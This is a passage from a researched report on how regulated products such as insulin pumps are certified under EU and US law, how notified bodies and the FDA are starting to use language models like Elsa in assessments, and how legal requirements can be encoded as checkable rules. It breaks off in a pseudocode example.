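# Language models as automated compliance certifiers for regulated products

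## How products are approved against legal rules

Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. Pacemakers, lifts, toys and radio equipment must go through it before they can legally be sold in the European Union, and from December 2027 some AI systems will too. In every case, a law sets requirements, the manufacturer collects evidence, and someone compares the evidence with the requirements. Legal systems differ in who makes that comparison and who is responsible for it.

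EU product laws share a template, the New Legislative Framework, which consists of three legal acts on accreditation, the marketing of products and market surveillance. A guide for companies by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists its main parts: technical standards, a file of evidence, an assessment, a signed declaration, the CE marking, and authorities that police the market afterwards. The CE marking, the pair of letters on the underside of a kettle or a phone charger, indicates conformity but does not prove it. For many products, nobody outside the company has examined the product or its file of evidence.

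### One device, from requirement to surveillance

An insulin pump that reads a patient's glucose level and adjusts the dose by itself falls under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in May 2021 and sorts devices into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. The pump belongs in class III because its own measurement determines the treatment, so a wrong reading can lead to a wrong dose.

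The legal requirements are broad. The pump must perform as its manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits. Engineers use technical standards to turn these requirements into design targets. One international standard, ISO 14971, sets out how to identify and control a device's risks, and another describes how to measure whether an infusion pump delivers the dose it was set to deliver. Some standards are harmonised under EU law, which means that a product that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. In October 2025, the European Commission added standards for surgical drapes, face masks and sterilisers to the list of harmonised standards for medical devices (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

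A laboratory then runs the pump for days, measures the flow, blocks the tube to see whether the alarm sounds, and checks electrical safety. Programmers test the software, and doctors collect clinical evidence from patients. All of this goes into the technical documentation, the manufacturer's file of evidence that the product meets the requirements. For a class III device, the file can run to thousands of pages of design drawings, risk analysis, test reports, clinical evaluation, labels and instructions.

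The manufacturer then applies to a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU member state to assess products before they may be sold. Its assessors do two things. They audit the company's quality management system, partly on site, to see whether the factory can go on making the pump as designed, and they examine the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) limits how long each step may take:

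- 30 days to review the application and sign the contract
- 120 days for the audit of the quality management system
- 90 days for the examination of the product file
- 20 days for the decision and the certificate

The audit and the file review normally run in parallel, so the limits add up to 170 days, not counting interruptions. The body may pause the count up to four times during the audit and up to four times during the file review while the manufacturer answers questions or corrects a fault.

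If the finding is positive, the notified body issues its certificates. The manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the pump with the notified body's number beside it, and may then sell it throughout the EU. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for the product.

After certification, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, sometimes unannounced. The manufacturer must report serious incidents, within 15 days at most under the current rules, and must ask the notified body before making a substantial change to the approved design. Certificates last for up to five years. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to simplify the device rules would replace that limit with periodic reviews scaled to the device's risk. Certificates can also end early. Eglovitch (2026),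 in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reported 1,090 withdrawals in 2025, for reasons ranging from manufacturers going out of business to bad results in unannounced audits.

### Three routes to market

An independent body assessed the pump, but a manual wheelchair, a class I device, takes a much shorter route. Its manufacturer compiles the technical documentation, decides that the wheelchair complies, signs the declaration and applies the CE marking, all without a notified body. Any outside check comes later, when a market surveillance authority asks to see the file or an accident draws attention to the product.

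In the United States, a public regulator makes the decision itself. For the riskiest devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval, in which the company submits evidence and the agency's staff judge whether it gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. In September 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G this way. It was the first insulin pump on the American market that adjusted a patient's background dose automatically. Most moderate-risk devices go through a lighter procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Many simple devices need no review before sale.

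Unlike the FDA, a European notified body may be a private company. The manufacturer can usually choose among several bodies, and it pays the fees of the one it chooses. A body known for being strict may lose customers to others, so the European system depends heavily on someone supervising these bodies.

### Accreditation and designation

Accreditation is a check on the laboratories, inspectors and certification companies that assess products. Under a 2008 EU regulation, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which examines these organizations against international standards. Its experts read the applicant's procedures, check its finances and ownership for conflicts of interest, test the competence of its staff, and watch them carry out an audit. They accredit the applicant only for named activities, so accreditation to test electrical safety doesn't cover sterility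 testing. The accreditation bodies of different countries also evaluate one another.

Designation is a separate step in which a government gives an organisation the legal power to assess products under a particular law. In many sectors the designating authority relies on accreditation, but for medical devices it carries out its own assessment with experts from the Commission and other member states.

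Both procedures examine an organisation, its people and its methods. They do not repeat its individual findings, and they have not made those findings uniform. The European Commission justified the 2026 time limits by saying that notified bodies' practices "diverge significantly". When a certificate came up for renewal, for instance, one body would look at a few selected documents while another repeated almost the whole assessment. The human benchmark for judging an automated assessment therefore varies from body to body.

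### The route for high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the same template. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, which must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the existing product laws listed in Annex I, and that product needs third-party assessment.

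The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted text of the simplification agreement, postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

| High-risk AI system | Example | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
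|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III biometric systems | Facial recognition at a distance | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards applied | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Dosing software in an insulin pump | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

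For most Annex III uses, then, the AI Act requires the provider to assess its own system, as a wheelchair's manufacturer does. The Act calls this procedure internal control, and no outside body sees the technical documentation before the system goes on the market. According to AESIA, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the system's design process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match that documentation.

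Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission issues in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess both the quality management system and the documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does this assessment instead.

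Products under Annex I, Section A keep their own approval procedure, with the AI requirements added to it. The body that assesses the insulin pump will also have to assess its dosing software against the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that a product does not need an outside assessor merely because it contains high-risk AI. If a product law lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess their own products, they may still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies already working under the product laws may also assess AI systems if their earlier designation covered certain conditions of independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery is no longer in this group, and the Commission is to add AI requirements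 to the machinery rules instead, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Language models, checkers and certifiers

Much of this work is reading, which is why people have begun using language models for it. An assessor takes a requirement, looks for the passage in the file that addresses it, and judges whether that passage is good enough.

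A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next word or fragment is, selects one, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves chance, so the same question about the same file can produce a different answer on a second run. An operator can remove most of this variation by setting the program to always select the most probable fragment. Some may remain, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, and when two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is selected and all the text that follows. Answers also vary with the wording of the question, the order of the documents and the version of the model. A conventional program that compares a measured voltage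 with a limit does not vary in these ways.

When such a program reviews a file, it acts as a checker, which is a tool or person that compares evidence with a requirement and reports the result. A spreadsheet, a laboratory technician or the manufacturer's own compliance officer can be a checker. A certifier is a body that issues positive findings others may rely on and is accountable for them. Hospitals buy the insulin pump without repeating its tests because a notified body has certified it.

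The certifier may use the same tests and checklists as the checker, but it adds independence, authority and accountability. It is independent because it has no stake in the pump's design or sales beyond its fee. It has authority because the pump cannot be lawfully sold without its certificate. It is accountable to the state, which can withdraw its designation, and perhaps to patients in court. These three properties do not always occur together. For example, a manufacturer that declares its own wheelchair compliant has the legal authority to do so and answers for the result, but it is not independent.

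A model can clearly check compliance, but it is much less clear whether it can supply any part of what a certifier adds. Greater accuracy would not settle the question. Even a model that read every file perfectly would have no designation that an authority could withdraw, and its independence would also be open to doubt if the manufacturer chose, configured and ran it.

### Capacity, delay and cost

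The case for automation starts from experience with medical devices. According to the European Commission, very few notified bodies had been designated when the current rules took effect, which created a bottleneck. Legislators have since extended the transitional periods for older devices more than once, to the end of 2027 or 2028 depending on the risk class.

The fullest official figures are in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the Commission that all 52 notified bodies answered. By the end of October 2025, they had received 31,863 applications under the Medical Devices Regulation and issued about 17,600 certificates. The difference between these totals does not measure the backlog, because some applications are requests to change existing certificates and one application can lead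 to several certificates. Among bodies that had issued certificates covering both a quality management system and a product, 53% said this typically took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and another 28% said 19 to 24 months. Both ranges are far longer than the 170 days, excluding interruptions, that the new limits allow.

A shortage of assessors now explains less of this than one might expect. Cumulative figures in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), published by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, imply that its members received about 3,000 applications and issued some 700 certificates in 2021. In 2025 they received about 5,000 and issued nearly 4,300. The membership has changed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap has narrowed a good deal. Notified bodies also cut staff in 2025 as work declined. According to Eglovitch, the number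 of employees engaged in conformity assessment fell by 8% and the number of subcontractors by 21%. Team-NB warned that this capacity will be slow to return because an assessor takes 12 to 18 months to train.

The AI Act may cause another shortage of notified bodies. According to Taylor, Team-NB told the Commission in October 2025 that a lack of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the application of the Act, which requires these bodies to employ AI specialists. The association has a financial interest, as it asked in the same statement for compensation for its members' rising costs. Still, legislators also cited delays in assessment arrangements as a reason for postponing the rules.

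The European Commission evaluated the device rules and concluded that they had made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost, especially for small firms, which make up about 90% of the industry. It estimates that its proposed simplifications to the law would save more than €3 billion a year. This estimate does not measure what software could save under current law.

A good part of the delay begins with the manufacturers. Only 14 of the 51 bodies designated for medical devices told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Bodies cited incomplete files 149 times as a reason for refusing applications, and their own lack of resources 26 times. In an earlier round of the Commission's survey, summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, manufacturers accounted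 for 58% of the total processing time and notified bodies for 42%. If those proportions still hold, a tool could save a good deal of time just by finding the gaps in a file before the manufacturer submits it.

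## What language models now do in certification, and who decides

Finding the gaps in a manufacturer's file is one of several jobs a language model can do in an assessment. The table below sorts these jobs into four degrees of delegation, based on how much of the assessor's work the model takes over. It also shows where three systems fall: IDAS, the document analysis system of the German notified body TÜV SÜD; the application portal of the French notified body GMED; and Elsa, the FDA's internal AI assistant.

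| Degree of delegation | What the software does | What people still do | Systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and drafting | Finds passages, summarises or translates them, drafts questions and reports | Read the evidence and judge it | IDAS, Elsa |
| Checking completeness | Reports which documents are missing and where documents disagree | Judge whether the contents are good enough | IDAS; in development at GMED |
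| Recommending a finding | Proposes that a requirement is met, or that a site is low-risk | Accept or reject the proposal | Some uses of Elsa and other FDA tools |
| Issuing the decision | Grants or refuses approval | Handle complaints and appeals | None of the three |

A task that seems administrative can be part of the assessment. The British and German national accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, give translation as an example in their joint bulletin of March 2026, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. Translating an office email is administrative work, but translating a technical file is part of the assessment, because the assessor judges the product on the translated text. Similarly, if an assessor reads only a model's summary, the model has in practice recommended a finding, even if its makers describe it as a search tool.

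### Two European notified bodies

Staff of TÜV SÜD and GMED described their systems at a conference in Lisbon in May 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Euro Convergence*). Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said IDAS, the company's system, was most valuable for simple tasks. It checks whether a file is complete, compares blocks of text for consistency, recognises references to standards and guidance, marks changes between versions, and runs searches. TÜV SÜD has trained it on data from manufacturers who volunteered.

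For the insulin pump, a tool of this kind could report that the file has no risk analysis under ISO 14971, or that the label and the clinical evaluation describe the pump's purpose differently. An assessor can confirm either finding in a few minutes by opening the documents. Judging whether the pump's remaining risks are acceptable is a different kind of task, and Fischer did not list it among the tool's tasks.

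GMED has moved more slowly. Tom Patten, one of its managers, said it had deliberately built its online portal, GMED Connect, before deciding which parts of it needed AI. Manufacturers use the portal to register their application and devices and to receive a quote. GMED is working on AI for simple tasks similar to TÜV SÜD's, such as checks before the assessment begins. It is also looking for a way to read manufacturers' data without moving it out of their systems, partly because of cybersecurity concerns.

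In Al-Faruque's account, neither man gave error rates or time savings, so these descriptions show what the tools are for but not how well they work. They may also understate how much assessors use AI. Erik Vollebregt, the lawyer who chaired the panel, said he could tell that some auditors had adopted it because their questions had become "more polished and also more prolific". That is one lawyer's impression, but it suggests that individual staff use language models in assessments on their own as well as through official systems. Vollebregt also knew of at least three public authorities working on AI for market surveillance.

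Both Fischer and Vollebregt expect the software of manufacturers and notified bodies to communicate directly. Vollebregt imagines the two sides' systems settling simple administrative matters between themselves, signing them off, and passing anything harder to a person. Software would then begin to issue decisions, though only minor ones.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA opened Elsa, a tool for reading, writing and summarising, to all its staff on 2 June 2025. The agency said at the launch that Elsa could condense reports of side effects, compare product labels and write code. Staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to identify high-priority targets for inspection. Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's language model, Claude.

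The first accounts from staff were mixed. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a reviewer who uploaded test reports and asked Elsa whether they deviated from ISO standards. Using Elsa this way already comes close to having it recommend a finding. The reviewer checked the answers and found two minor mistakes. Two senior officials had a worse impression. Elsa gave them the name of a former FDA commissioner as the current one, and one of them said its public data ended in April 2024.

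In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Researchers use the term hallucination for fluent model output that has no basis in fact. About a week later, the Washington news outlet NOTUS published *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, in which a reviewer described a similar problem. Elsa had seemed to quote an FDA guidance document, and the quote was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the document. The reviewer had since stopped using Elsa for letters to companies when those letters cite guidance.

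The official replies changed within days. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, told CNN that he had not heard these concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. But a department spokesperson accepted the substance of the complaint, writing to NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

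The good and bad reports probably describe two ways of using the same tool. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, had said in June that Elsa cannot hallucinate when staff ask it about a library of documents and it has to cite them, but that it can when they use it without such a library, according to *FDA* (2025), a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The reviewer who reported two minor mistakes had uploaded the documents. The invented guidance is what one would expect from a model answering from its training data, and NOTUS's source said that Elsa had no access to the agency's files at the time.

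Still, Walsh overstated what citations can do. With a citation, the reader knows which document to check, but the model can misread that document or leave out the sentence that matters. We don't know how often Elsa did either, because a handful of anonymous accounts is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Use of Elsa still grew. In December 2025 the FDA reported that more than 70% of staff used it, and gave staff AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The agents' listed tasks included premarket reviews and "review validation". By April 2026, the health secretary was telling Congress that over 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

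On 6 May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents, analyse numerical data, read scanned pages and run agents that staff design. It also announced HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 of the agency's data sources and systems. Staff previously uploaded documents to each chat, but with HALO connected, Walsh said, "Elsa sits on top of our data". *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Sridhar Mantha, the agency's acting chief information officer, said HALO keeps the data of the FDA's different centres separate.

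This change makes Elsa more useful and its errors harder to notice. A reviewer who uploads a test report knows which report the answer should come from, but one who queries dozens of merged sources can't easily tell what the search missed. Athni (2026) warned in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that errors in retrieval or synthesis could now spread through the review process instead of staying within a single query.

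FDA officials said at a conference that May that a human remains "in the lead" and that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though Hogan Lovells noted that they would not rule out such decisions in the future. Some current uses go beyond search. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, by the lawyer Turow, describes how the agency uses AI to pick out low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections. Officials there also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about advertising, although the agency had publicly denied using it for enforcement. Choosing a factory for a short visit reduces the chance that an inspector will find a fault there. Because that choice does not approve a product, a rule that reserves only the final decision for people does not cover it.

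It is unclear who now directs this work. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Makary, Walsh and Mantha had all left their posts by late July. The acting commissioner at the time said AI remained a top priority, but a former FDA official told Bilodeau that the governance of AI across the agency had become unclear. The post of commissioner has since changed hands, and on 1 December Gardner (2026) reported another temporary appointment, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

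### What a new model does to an old validation

The FDA also changed Elsa's underlying model. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reported that, within days of the order, a banner on an internal FDA website announced that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model. Athni confirms that the FDA made the switch.

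Validation means testing a tool, by a documented procedure, to show that it is accurate enough for a particular job. The result applies to the configuration that the testers used. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, describe Elsa as a retrieval-augmented generation system, in which the language model receives passages found by a search before it answers. Software converts the FDA's documents and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, selects the passages closest to the question, adds them to written instructions, and sends everything to the model. Elsa's developers had tuned these components to Claude, so Chew and Yang conclude that the change of model requires the FDA to re-engineer and revalidate the whole chain.

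They may overstate the engineering involved, because the search step in such systems often runs on separate software that doesn't change when the language model does. Their point about testing holds either way, because the accuracy of an answer depends on the passages, the instructions and the model together, and changing one of them can alter the result. The two minor mistakes that a reviewer found in June 2025 are evidence about Claude in that version of Elsa, but they don't show how many mistakes Gemini would make with the same reports.

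An organisation that changes models can rerun its earlier tests on the new model and compare the scores, if it has kept the test files and the right answers. It cannot assume that the old score, or what its staff have learned about where the old model tends to fail, applies to the new one. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write instructions for the model, and that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

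Under UKAS's own earlier bulletin, which has the same title as the joint one, a conformity assessment body that changes a validated AI system should determine the effect of the change and revalidate the system if the change affects the original validation. This applies to configuration changes as well as new software, and UKAS expects the validation before the changed system goes into use. The FDA is a regulator and does not answer to UKAS, but a British certification company that replaced its model as the FDA did would have to explain how it had tested the replacement.

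It is hard to tell from outside whether the FDA did anything equivalent. In March, *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026) found little public information about a timeline, a testing plan or the criteria for accepting the new system. In May, officials described REN Bench, an automated framework that tests the output of language models against the FDA's own datasets. It is suited to this kind of testing, but Turow's account of it includes no scores or comparison of the two models. A comparison would also have to allow for other changes. According to Chew and Yang, the original Elsa ran on Amazon's government cloud, whereas the FDA says version 4.0 runs on Google's. HALO also changed which documents the search can reach.

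For applications that were under review at the time, the official record may contain conflicting analyses if reviewers used Claude for the first half of a file and Gemini for the second. Chew and Yang think a company could use such conflicts to challenge the decision in court, and they advise companies to ask the FDA which model it used. Both work for a firm that sells advice on these matters, and they report no case in which this has happened.

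### What the accreditation bodies expect

The UKAS and DAkkS bulletins create no new requirements and instead explain how existing standards apply when a body uses AI.

On competence, UKAS expects staff to be able to use the system and to recognise and evaluate unexpected output. This is demanding, because an assessor has to know which tests a file should contain to notice that a summary has left out a failed one. UKAS treats excessive reliance on AI as an impartiality issue, a form of bias that a body must manage, and suggests audits, training and human oversight as remedies.

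Confidentiality is a practical obstacle because technical files contain trade secrets. UKAS warns certification bodies that sharing client information with an outside AI provider may breach agreements they have already signed, and it expects them to tell clients in advance which of their information they will use to build datasets for AI. The joint bulletin mentions processing data locally and preventing the model from training on it. TÜV SÜD's use of volunteers and GMED's wish to leave data in manufacturers' own systems both respond to this concern.

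UKAS expects a body to test the system before using it and to withdraw it if the output becomes questionable. The body should then examine how the defect affected earlier assessments and, where necessary, notify clients and recall the work. A fault in a shared tool may affect every file it has processed since the last update, whereas one assessor's mistake is mostly limited to that assessor's files. A body can therefore only carry out a recall if it has recorded which version of the tool it used on each file.

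Responsibility stays with the certification body, which should assign someone to decide whether the AI system is fit for use and to authorise it. UKAS and DAkkS also require bodies to tell their accreditation body when they introduce AI and to describe the system, its role in the assessment and how far they rely on it. They distinguish between using AI for administrative support, using it for advice or decision support, and any attempt to delegate decisions to it. Safeguards should become stricter as reliance grows. UKAS goes further and wants bodies to publish how they use, validate and monitor their AI systems.

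When a standard assigns the final certification decision to a competent person, the joint bulletin forbids a body from substituting an AI system, "regardless of the system's technical specifications". A more accurate system would therefore still be barred unless the standards changed. Vollebregt described the law on notified bodies similarly, as a system built on "qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". He added that the human should make the decision and not merely be "in the loop".

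### Testing the human-decision rule

Suppose two assessors must each decide whether to approve the dosing accuracy of the insulin pump. The first reads the laboratory's report and finds that the test used an earlier version of the tubing. She asks the manufacturer whether the new tubing delivers the same flow and waits for the answer before deciding. The second approves the pump after reading a model's summary, which correctly states that the pump delivered the set dose within the permitted error but does not mention the tubing.

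Both cases satisfy the rule because a qualified person made the decision in each. But only the first assessor examined the evidence. The second could not have found the problem however carefully he read, because the summary left it out. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because they give the reader nothing to look up. The FDA staff who looked for the invented guidance could discover that it did not exist.

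Fischer set the same limit, saying that decisions must rest "on the actual documentation, and not on some summary output". The FDA goes further for Elsa 4.0, promising that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation". If they literally did so, Elsa would save little time. At its launch, Makary quoted a reviewer who said that a job of two to three days now took six minutes. Nobody can check two days' reading in six minutes, so either the figure left out the checking or the reviewer checked only part of the material. But another employee told CNN, as Futurism reported, that the vigilance Elsa required wasted a lot of time.

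A sensible middle course between reading the whole file and reading only the summary is for an assessor to use the model as an index, open every passage it cites, and read the riskiest parts of the file in full. For the pump, those parts would include the dosing tests and the risk analysis, while the model could help with label formatting. This works only if the body decides beforehand which parts a person must read, because an assessor who relies on the model's selection will miss whatever it leaves out.

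A signature is poor evidence that the assessor did any of this reading, and a detailed written report is not much better, because a language model can draft that as well. Notified bodies must prepare an assessment report on each technical file, and an EU expert group has issued guidance on what it should contain, according to RAPS's *MDCG guidance addresses NB assessments of technical documentation under MDR*. Records of which documents the assessor opened, and for how long, add some evidence, although a person can open a page without reading it.

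The number of recommendations that assessors change can indicate whether they are catching a model's errors, but only if separate tests have measured the model's error rate. Without that rate, few changes could simply mean that the model is excellent. Suppose tests have shown that 3 in every 100 of a model's recommendations are wrong. A set of 1,000 recommendations should then contain about 30 errors. If the assessors changed only two recommendations, they almost certainly let most of the errors through.

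A body can also test its assessors by planting known faults, such as a summary that omits a failed test, and counting how many they catch. Or it can have a second assessor review a sample of files without seeing the model's output, and compare the two sets of findings. The bulletins prescribe neither method, but UKAS expects bodies to monitor the performance of staff who use AI and to show that the monitoring works, so an accreditation body has grounds to ask for such results.

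There are good reasons to keep the decision with a person even if models read documents well. An assessor can question the manufacturer, visit the factory, and refuse to sign. The panel in Lisbon also agreed that people remain responsible for errors that AI introduces. Steven Musser, an FDA official, raised a more technical objection at the May conference. He said a model may count 100 papers that find a substance dangerous and three that do not, without weighing the quality of the studies, and that its answers can vary from one query to the next. His objection concerns current tools and may weaken as models improve, but the reasons based on authority and responsibility would remain.

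The opposing argument is that working conditions can turn the human decision into a formality. Patten observed that people look for the easiest path and that AI is very convenient. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, adds to this risk, as does a shortage of staff. According to Athni, the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Athni also fears that reviewers who rarely handle the original evidence will gradually lose the skill to judge it.

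Extra layers of review help less than they appear to. Walsh reassured his audience in 2025 that "a lot of eyes" review everything the FDA sends out, and notified bodies also divide a certification decision among several people. But if these reviewers all work from the same summary, they will all miss any facts it omits, so a second reviewer adds protection mainly by checking the file itself.

A human decision that has become a formality may be worse than an openly automated one, because hospitals and patients believe that an expert has examined the product. One remedy would be to let software settle some narrow checks without a signature and give assessors more time for the difficult ones. Vollebregt imagines a similar arrangement for administrative matters. UKAS and DAkkS permit such automation for administrative tasks that do not affect conformity decisions, but not for the decisions themselves,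 however simple. Relaxing that limit would be defensible only for requirements precise enough for a program to decide from the facts in the file.

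## Turning a legal rule into a specification a machine can check

A program can decide whether a product meets a legal requirement only after someone has restated the requirement as a specification, a version precise enough that any given set of facts either satisfies it or does not. Writing laws or regulations as executable code is called rules as code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) traces hand-built executable law back to 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog. In Prolog, a programmer states logical rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

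The approach suits some laws better than others. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) applies it to law with well-defined terms and little need for human judgement, such as family benefits. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) notes that most existing code covers legislation that "can be expressed as an arithmetic operation". Product law is harder to encode because a single sentence often mixes precise conditions with ones that require judgement.

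### From a sentence of law to a list of facts

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers, phone apps and smart door locks. It excludes medical devices such as the insulin pump. One of its requirements concerns a product's default settings. If every lock of a model comes with the same password, for example, a burglar who learns it can open any lock whose owner hasn't changed the password.

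The encoder, the person or model that writes the specification, first has to find the applicable provision. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the requirement is in Annex I, Part I, point (2)(b). Products must have "a secure by default configuration" when they reach the market, unless the manufacturer and a business user agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The configuration includes the possibility of resetting the product to its original state.

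That sentence is not enough by itself. The encoder also needs three passages from other parts of the Act:

- The opening words of point (2) impose the requirement only "where applicable", on the basis of the manufacturer's cybersecurity risk assessment.
- Recital 64, in the preamble, describes a tailor-made product as one fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user, where both sides have explicitly agreed to different contractual terms.
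- Articles 69 and 71 apply the requirement from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then come under it only if someone substantially modifies them later.

Rules are often scattered like this. Bae needed at least five provisions from four layers of law to decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise in March 2017. Ordinary search tools can also return the wrong version of a provision. Bae cites a test on French tax law in which standard retrieval-augmented generation never found the version that applied on the relevant date.

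The next steps are to split the provision into conditions and define each term. The sentence in Annex I contains four conditions: a secure configuration, a reset function, a tailor-made product, and an agreement with the business user. Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala so that the programmer must declare every person, object and quantity before writing any rule about them. This forces the programmer to notice undefined terms early.

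"Tailor-made" is one of these terms. Under recital 64, a product is tailor-made only if the manufacturer has fitted it to the particular purpose of the company buying it. OSADL, an industry cooperative for open-source software, says in *How does the CRA handle products that have been manufactured* (2026) that it is not yet clear how far the exception covers products developed under contract.

"Secure" is an open-ended requirement that takes judgement to apply, so the program can only take it as a yes-or-no input from an assessor or from a test against a technical standard. The program also needs a yes-or-no input for whether the requirement applies. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that the manufacturer must decide this in its risk assessment, even if it uses harmonised standards, and must document any requirement it considers inapplicable.

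### Rules with exceptions

Lawmakers usually state a general rule first and add the exceptions afterward, sometimes many paragraphs later. Programmers often have to list the exceptions first, because the program stops at the first case that matches. This reordering makes it hard for a lawyer to compare the code with the law.

Default logic is a formal system for reasoning with general rules and exceptions. A default has three parts, written a : b / c. If a is true and b is consistent with everything else known, then c follows. For the secure configuration requirement, a could be "this is a product with digital elements", b "no tailor-made agreement covers it", and c "it needs a secure default configuration". Unlike ordinary logic, default logic allows a new fact to cancel a conclusion, so the conclusion that a lock needs a secure configuration would no longer hold if a valid agreement turned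 up. Prioritised default logic, the version Merigoux and colleagues chose, also ranks the defaults in case several apply at once.

In Catala, each piece of code sits beside the legal paragraph it implements. According to *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing Catala programs, programmers can also define the general rule and its exceptions in different parts of the code, just as the law does. Bernabei, Bramante and colleagues, in *Beyond Checklists*, describe how the language then evaluates a rule:

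1. The program evaluates the exceptions, including any exceptions to those exceptions.
2. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its result and ignores the general rule.
3. If two or more apply and the code does not rank them, the program stops with a conflict error.
4. If none applies, the program tests the general rule's own condition. If the condition is true, it returns the general rule's result.
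5. If the condition is false, it returns an empty value, which means that the rule does not apply.

CUTECat notes that a gap in the law can also cause an error, because the program may need a value that no rule supplies. But Catala treats yes-or-no conditions as false unless a rule makes them true, so a missing rule there produces "not met" without an error.

The Cyber Resilience Act shows why the conflict error is useful. Suppose an encoder writes two exceptions to the secure configuration requirement, one for tailor-made products and one for products to which the manufacturer has documented that the requirement does not apply. A custom-built controller might qualify for both. Either exception would excuse it from the requirement, but under recital 55, a manufacturer that relies on inapplicability should still use other means, such as warning users, to address any risks it has identified.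 The exception for tailor-made products has no such condition. A conventional program would apply whichever exception the programmer typed first. Catala stops with an error, and a lawyer has to decide which exception takes priority.

### Three products and one misread contract

In plain pseudocode, with only the exception for tailor-made products, the rule looks like this:

```
facts:
  secure_default    the product ships in a secure configuration
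  reset_possible    the user can reset it to its original state
  tailor_made       the maker fitted it to a particular purpose
                    for a particular business user
  agreed_otherwise  that user explicitly agreed to a different
                    configuration

general rule:
  if secure_default and reset_possible: PASS
  otherwise: FAIL

exception (overrides the general rule):
  if tailor_made and agreed_otherwise: PASS
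```

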